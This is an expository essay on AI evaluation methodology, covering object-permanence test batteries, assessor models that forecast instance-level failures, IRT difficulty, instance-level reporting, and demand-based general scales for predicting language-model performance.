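Unlike distance, many of the capabilities that interest psychologists have no obvious scale. One is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Psychologists have studied it in humans for about a century and in other animals for at least 50 years. At EBeM, Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) presented O-PIAAGETS, a battery of object permanence tests with more than 13,000 instances, in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*.

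This was the workshop's clearest case of cross-system evaluation, because the tests come from animal experiments, and children can play them as a video game. In one test, adapted from primate research, a reward drops behind one of three screens and the agent must choose a ramp. It can't go back if it chooses wrongly. In another, from an experiment with day-old chicks, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and when they come back on, the reward can be in only one place.

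Each test has a control version in which the reward stays visible. Without this control, a tester couldn't distinguish an agent that forgets hidden objects from one that can't climb a ramp.

In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave part of the battery to 30 children aged four to seven. They also tested a program that followed simple rules and had no memory, and ten agents trained with PPO and Dreamer-v3, two leading learning algorithms of the time. The children passed 73.63% of their tasks, the rule-following program 42.79% and the best learning agent 20.16%.

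Those are aggregate scores over different sets of tasks. The agents played 4,202 tasks, but the children had time for only 51 of them. About three-quarters of the children's tasks tested object permanence, compared with 44% of the agents', so the children's set was probably harder.

The control tasks are more informative than the totals. In a test where the reward falls into one of several holes, the best learning agent passed 70% of the tasks when the reward stayed visible and 6% when it disappeared from view, as expected of an agent that can reach a reward but lacks object permanence. In the test with three screens, the same agent passed about 1% of the controls and none of the real tests. Its failure on the real tests is no evidence about object permanence, because it could hardly do the task even with the reward in plain view. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues concluded that only the children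 showed robust object permanence.

High scores can also mislead, as Burden and colleagues found when they split into two teams. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on part of the battery. The other team saw only those results and used a statistical model that linked each task's demands to seven capabilities, including memory, vision and climbing ramps. The team described about 75% of the agents correctly.

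The model missed the "fraudsters", two agents that went to where they had last seen the reward and passed 99% and 94% of the tasks. Only the chick test could expose them, and the battery had 36 chick tasks that required object permanence, compared with 359 three-screen tasks. A capability estimate, like an average, can therefore hide the few instances that matter unless the tester gives them extra weight.

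The statistical model also depends on the researchers' assumptions about which capabilities a task requires and how they combine. Amanda Seed of the University of St Andrews, who studies chimpanzees and children, explained in her invited talk that such assumptions are hard to check. Almost any task draws on several abilities at once, which psychologists call the task impurity problem.

Her team was studying executive function, roughly the ability to control one's own attention and impulses. They measured each component with several kinds of task, to separate the ability from the peculiarities of any single task. Results on the tasks shared some variance, so whatever caused individuals to do well on one seemed to help on others. But the team couldn't determine what structure explained the shared variance, or whether there were further, more specific abilities.

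If that is difficult with chimpanzees and children, a machine's profile of seven named capabilities is best treated as a hypothesis. The profile may predict results well even if it divides the capabilities in the wrong places. Seed still recommended checking whether tests of the same ability agree and whether tests of different abilities diverge, and a tester could apply the same check to machines.

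### What existing tests measure

Anyone choosing a benchmark also needs to know whether it is meant to measure a capability. *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments* (Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) lists 18 questions, or "facets", to ask about any benchmark, competition or dataset. They are grouped under validity, consistency and fairness, following the American standards for educational and psychological testing. One facet is whether the test measures a capability or performance on a task. Another is whether the result reflects only what the tester wants to measure or is "contaminated" by other skills. Others cover how realistic the test is, whether it is marked automatically and whether it adapts to the system being tested.

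Four students of AI rated 23 tests, including ImageNet for recognising images, GLUE for language and a RoboCup league for robot football. All four rated the first 13, and two rated each of the other ten. They consistently agreed on seven facets, moderately agreed on five and often disagreed on six. Some facets were easy to agree on, such as a test's purpose, which is research for nearly all the tests.

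The raters agreed least on whether a test assessed a task or a capability, and were unanimous for only nine of the 23 tests. Cohn and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to unclear or conflicting descriptions of the tests and partly to the question itself. Recognising objects, for example, could count as a task or as a visual capability. This complicates capability-oriented evaluation, which depends on the distinction.

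The raters classified most of the capability tests as contaminated and all the task tests as specific. This contrast is partly due to the instructions, which steered raters towards calling task tests specific. Contamination was especially common in the language tests, and Cohn and colleagues point out that even basic competence in a language requires many other things.

In a later chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Cohn and Hernández-Orallo extended the ratings to 36 tests and concluded that people can apply the facets relatively reliably. But the raters still disagreed on between a third and a half of the tests for five facets, including the one about capability.

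The OECD had its own session at EBeM, on its project about AI and the future of skills. Stuart Elliott, who works on the project, argued that policymakers and the public need different evaluations from the ones computer scientists use among themselves, although computer scientists will have to do much of the design. Cohn, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Songül Tolan of the European Commission joined him for the discussion. A ministry planning for changes in employment can do little with a GLUE score, but it could use a statement about what kinds of reading a system can handle, provided the test behind the statement measures that.

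Adina Williams of Facebook AI Research, the other invited speaker, argued that quantitative metrics alone were unlikely to give a complete picture of a model's performance. Language-processing researchers had moved from single benchmarks to large suites such as GLUE and BIG-bench, which gave them many more measurements of each model. They then had to decide how to combine the results and what to do when a model improved on one measure but got worse on another, and running all the tests took a lot of computing. Williams wanted more annotations based on theory, which the method in *Not a Number* also requires.

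Her argument applies to capability profiles too, since they are also sets of numbers. The fraudsters' profiles looked excellent, but someone watching a real agent of that kind take the chick test would see it head for the spot where the reward was last visible and fall into the lava.

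## Predicting success case by case, from the 2022 papers to 2026

Evaluators want a capability profile mainly so that they can forecast how a system will do on a job it hasn't tried. Five months before EBeM, Hernandez-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, suggested getting the forecast directly, by training a second model to make it. They call this second model an assessor and write it as

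R̂(r | π, μ)

where π is a profile of the system, μ is the new instance and r is the result. A profile might contain the system's size and design. The assessor learns from old test results, and each record consists of a system, an instance and the result. Given a system and a new instance, it outputs a probability for each possible result. If the marking is simply right or wrong, the output is the chance of success.

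The title plays on a well-known form of cheating, in which researchers train a system on the questions they will use to test it. An assessor also trains on the test, but it learns where the system fails. The three researchers proposed giving every deployed AI system its own assessor. An average score can be seen as a very crude assessor, since it gives the same forecast for every instance.

### Forecasting the failures of GPT-3

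At EBeM, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), including Hernández-Orallo, tried the idea on language models in *Reject Before You Run*. The task was data wrangling, or putting spreadsheet entries into a single format. A prompt might show the model a few dates in two notations and then give it a new date to convert. The researchers had about 232,000 results from four versions of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. The models ranged from 2 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

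Their assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees whose votes were pooled. The trees used simple features, such as whether the text contained a dot or started with a digit, and facts about the model, such as its size. The researchers put all the results for each instance in either the training set or the test set, so that the assessor couldn't learn from one model's failure on an instance and use it to predict another model's failure on the same instance.

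The assessor's AUROC on the GPT-3 results was 0.916. AUROC is the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. GPT-3's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, scored slightly higher, at 0.929, but obtaining it requires paying to run GPT-3.

The researchers then tried not running GPT-3 on instances where the assessor's estimated chance of success was below 1%. This rule rejected 5,340 of about 24,600 attempts. Of these, 5,114 were failures (46% of all failures) and 226 were correct answers. A user would save about a fifth of the computing and lose under 2% of the correct answers.

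The assessor was overconfident, though. If the chances had been below 1%, no more than about 53 of the rejected attempts should have succeeded. The AUROC may also overstate how well it predicts success. The GPT-3 prompts contained between zero and ten examples, and in earlier tests the largest version got 56% right with one example and almost 90% with ten. An assessor can therefore separate many successes from failures using only the number of examples in the prompt. It was also never tested on a different kind of task.

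### Difficulty and noise

An assessor can predict that a system will fail on an instance, but it doesn't explain why. The instance may be hard for every system, which is what difficulty means in item response theory (IRT). But IRT can only measure the difficulty of instances that many systems have already attempted. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) trained standard regression models to estimate the difficulty of new instances. A tester can then ask whether a system failed because the instance was hard or for another reason.

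Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues used IRT difficulty to study robustness in another EBeM paper, *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*. They tested 18 classifiers, each representing a different family, on three datasets covering letters, digits and robot navigation. They estimated the difficulty of each instance from up to 2,000 earlier evaluations per dataset on OpenML, a site where researchers share detailed results.

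They then added random noise to the test instances. For a numerical feature, the noise had a standard deviation one-fifth of the feature's own. They compared each classifier's answers before and after the noise using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and about 0 for chance agreement. They didn't compare answers with the official labels, because enough noise can change the correct label. Kappa therefore measures stability here, and a classifier that repeats a wrong answer counts as robust.

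Noise usually changed the answers most on difficult instances. For some classifiers, such as naive Bayes, the amount of noise mattered more than the difficulty, and for a few neither made much difference. JRip, a rule-learning program, failed unexpectedly on easy digits. The easiest group of instances contained 479 sixes, but when every instance in the group was noisy, JRip labelled only 256 of the sixes correctly. Users are least prepared for failures on easy instances, and an average over all the instances would hide these failures.

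Fabra-Boluda and colleagues sorted the 18 classifiers into three clusters by robustness, which grouped some very different techniques together. The clusters are provisional because the study used only three datasets and one type of noise, and the researchers call the paper work in progress. A journal article, *Unveiling the robustness of machine learning families*, followed in 2024.

### Publishing every result

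Building an assessor or estimating IRT difficulty requires results for every instance. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues had trouble finding such results anywhere except on OpenML. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) raised the problem with a wider audience in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a three-page article in *Science*.

All nine EBeM organisers are among the article's 16 authors, as are five other people from the workshop's programme or committee, including Melanie Mitchell and Anthony Cohn. The article cites the paper that Odouard and Mitchell presented at EBeM but doesn't mention the workshop. The people and the argument are much the same, but that isn't enough to show that the article grew out of the workshop.

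Its main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed some cancers that all six found. A hospital that compared only their averages would not learn that it should probably use both.

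Burnell and colleagues want researchers to break results down by the features likely to matter, and to explain any averaging. They say benchmark builders should test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each instance with them. They also want researchers to release every system's result on every instance, with the labels. They acknowledge that this takes work and that dividing data into small groups can make chance differences look like findings. To reduce that risk, they recommend choosing the features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

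According to the article, only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully reported their results. The figure came from a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, so it was already old. The article's example of good practice was HELM, a language-model benchmark whose creators had released results for every instance.

More of this data has become available since then. For *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) got results for 38 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and for three versions of GPT-4o from the makers of another benchmark. They say that good sources covering many leading models are still not always easy to find, but that more benchmarks now come with instance-level results.

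This evidence covers leaderboards and benchmark makers. It doesn't show that AI developers release the instance-level results of their own tests, as the *Science* article called on companies to do. Mitchell had already noted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that changing journals' habits can't do everything, because so much development happens in industry. She suggested that regulatory approval, as for medical products, might be the next step.

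### How much work a user can hand over

Language models improved quickly after EBeM, but their failures remained hard to predict. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several model families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger and more heavily tuned ones had no range of easy questions that they could be relied on to answer correctly. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, a general system fails only on hard tasks, so these models lacked generality.

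*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), another paper he co-wrote, recommends forecasting whether an output will be valid rather than what it will be. This is much simpler, since it only requires mapping an input to a verdict on validity. But predictability can't be the only goal, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

PredictaBoard deals with this by scoring a language model and an assessor as a pair. The assessor makes its forecast without seeing the model's answer. The user then sets a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and rejects the questions with the lowest forecasts until the error rate on the rest falls below that limit. The pair's score is the share of questions that remain.

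Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the user tolerates 10% errors. If 15 of the 20 failures are among the 25 questions where the assessor forecasts the lowest chance of success, the user can reject those 25 and keep 75. Five of the 75 are wrong, or 6.7%. If the assessor only guesses, the error rate stays at about 20% however many questions the user rejects, so the user can keep almost nothing. A less accurate model with a good assessor may therefore be more useful than a more accurate model whose failures look random.

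Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 492 pairs of 41 models and 12 simple assessors that worked from the wording of the question. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Most did about as well as chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs did well at an error tolerance of 20%, which is unsurprising because the best model was already right 75% of the time. At 10% the share of usable questions dropped sharply, and below 5% it was close to zero. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark the assessors had not been trained on.

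That is far below the 0.916 on data wrangling. The text of a date shows what makes it easy or hard to reformat, but the wording of an exam question may reveal little about the knowledge and reasoning needed to answer it.

An assessor for one model also needs many of that model's results before it can make predictions. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce that number with an assessor that pools results from many models, so a tester needs to run a new model on only a few instances.

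### Fixed scales of demand

Zhou later led a larger project that describes each question by what it demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published it in *Nature* in April 2026 as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, with Hernández-Orallo as last author.

They use 18 scales. Eleven are for capabilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people think, and five are for fields of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. A written rubric describes each scale's levels, from 0 to "5 or above", with three examples per level. In the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) mention a classic puzzle in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for modelling minds and level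 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a consensus. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 normally counts as good. This is evidence that the rubrics are clear, but it can't show that the levels are correct. According to the preprint, there are no true levels to compare them with.

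A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only instances where no demand on another scale is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an accuracy of 62% on the relevant instances. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

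In IRT, difficulty depends on which systems took the test, so adding new models can change the estimated abilities of old ones. With fixed scales, a level 4 question stays at level 4 whichever systems answer it, and one model's measured ability doesn't depend on other models' results. A tester can also rate a new question before any system has attempted it. Standard IRT can't do this, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added a regression model in 2022.

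Some of the dependence remains because GPT-4o is an AI system. If a later model replaced it as the rater and applied the rubrics differently, every level could shift. Testers can at least detect this by having both models rate the same questions.

The scales help explain some contradictory results. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard requires levels around 4 and sometimes 5. The model's abilities on these scales were about 4.5 and 4.3. People can argue that the model reasons well or that it can't reason, depending on which result they cite.

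Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks measure what their makers say. They required a benchmark to have a wide range of levels on the capabilities it is meant to test and low levels on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but the demand that varied most usefully was attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a long text. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, and some benchmarks would pass under a more lenient rule. Still, this is the most systematic evidence so far for the EBeM organisers' complaint about construct validity.

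#### How well the scales predict

The researchers tested 15 language models, from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the instances right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict success from the demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these forests with two assessors that worked from the question's text, one using a standard numerical representation of the words and the other a fine-tuned Llama model.

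On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand-based assessor had an average AUROC of 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama. Its probabilities were more accurate, differing from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned Llama. When the researchers held back whole tasks from training, its AUROC was 0.81, against 0.79 for the fine-tuned Llama and 0.74 for the other assessor. When they held back whole benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.75, and those of the other two fell much further. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question would give an AUROC of 0.5, because every question would get the same probability.

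The scales predict success slightly better than a fine-tuned language model on unfamiliar tasks, and by a larger margin on unfamiliar benchmarks. A person can also read the reasons for a forecast. But the scales need a large language model to rate each question first. *Reject Before You Run* had avoided that much computation with an assessor that needed only about 1,450 simple comparisons per forecast. The extra computation makes sense if a wrong answer has serious consequences, but not if the aim is to save money on queries.

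A more serious problem is that the battery has very few good questions at the top of the scales, above level 5. The researchers therefore fix the far end of each curve by assuming that every system fails at level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight in the fit. The estimate for a model that passes nearly everything in the battery would depend heavily on that assumption. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, and Zhou and colleagues say that the scales need extending.

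Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks, so that models can be tested on fewer items. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) is about comparing AI with people, and draws on the general scales and on calls for more rigorous human baselines.

### In defence of the average

Averages are still used despite these criticisms, and for good reasons. They take almost no computation, and anyone can compare two of them. Burnell and colleagues agree that averages are easy to compare, and add that they show a system's performance at a glance. The alternatives require labelled instances or a separate assessor for each system, and a reader has to take in a profile of 18 numbers instead of one.

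If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, an average loses little information about which model is better. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Hernández-Orallo's own collaborators. Neither the capability measure in *Not a Number* nor IRT on video games changed the ranking of systems much. In PredictaBoard, the best pairs all contained models from the top quarter by average accuracy. Zhou and colleagues concede that average accuracy is somewhat useful for choosing between systems.

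These correlations are easy to overinterpret. When a sample runs from 10% accuracy to 84%, almost any sensible test will put the models in roughly the same order, but a buyer is usually choosing between two or three models near the top, where the gaps are small. Researchers also disagree about what explains the correlations. The 2025 preprint points out that two factor analyses of language models, which look for a few underlying abilities that could explain many scores, found different factors within months of each other.

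An average from a single run can also mislead. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested 12 language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. Because most of the models that finished were highly accurate, accuracy did little to distinguish the ones a medical school could use.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite one. Both results are averages, and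 they differ because Epoch AI changed the tasks and the marking, so the finding is evidence against the contents of the index more than against averaging.
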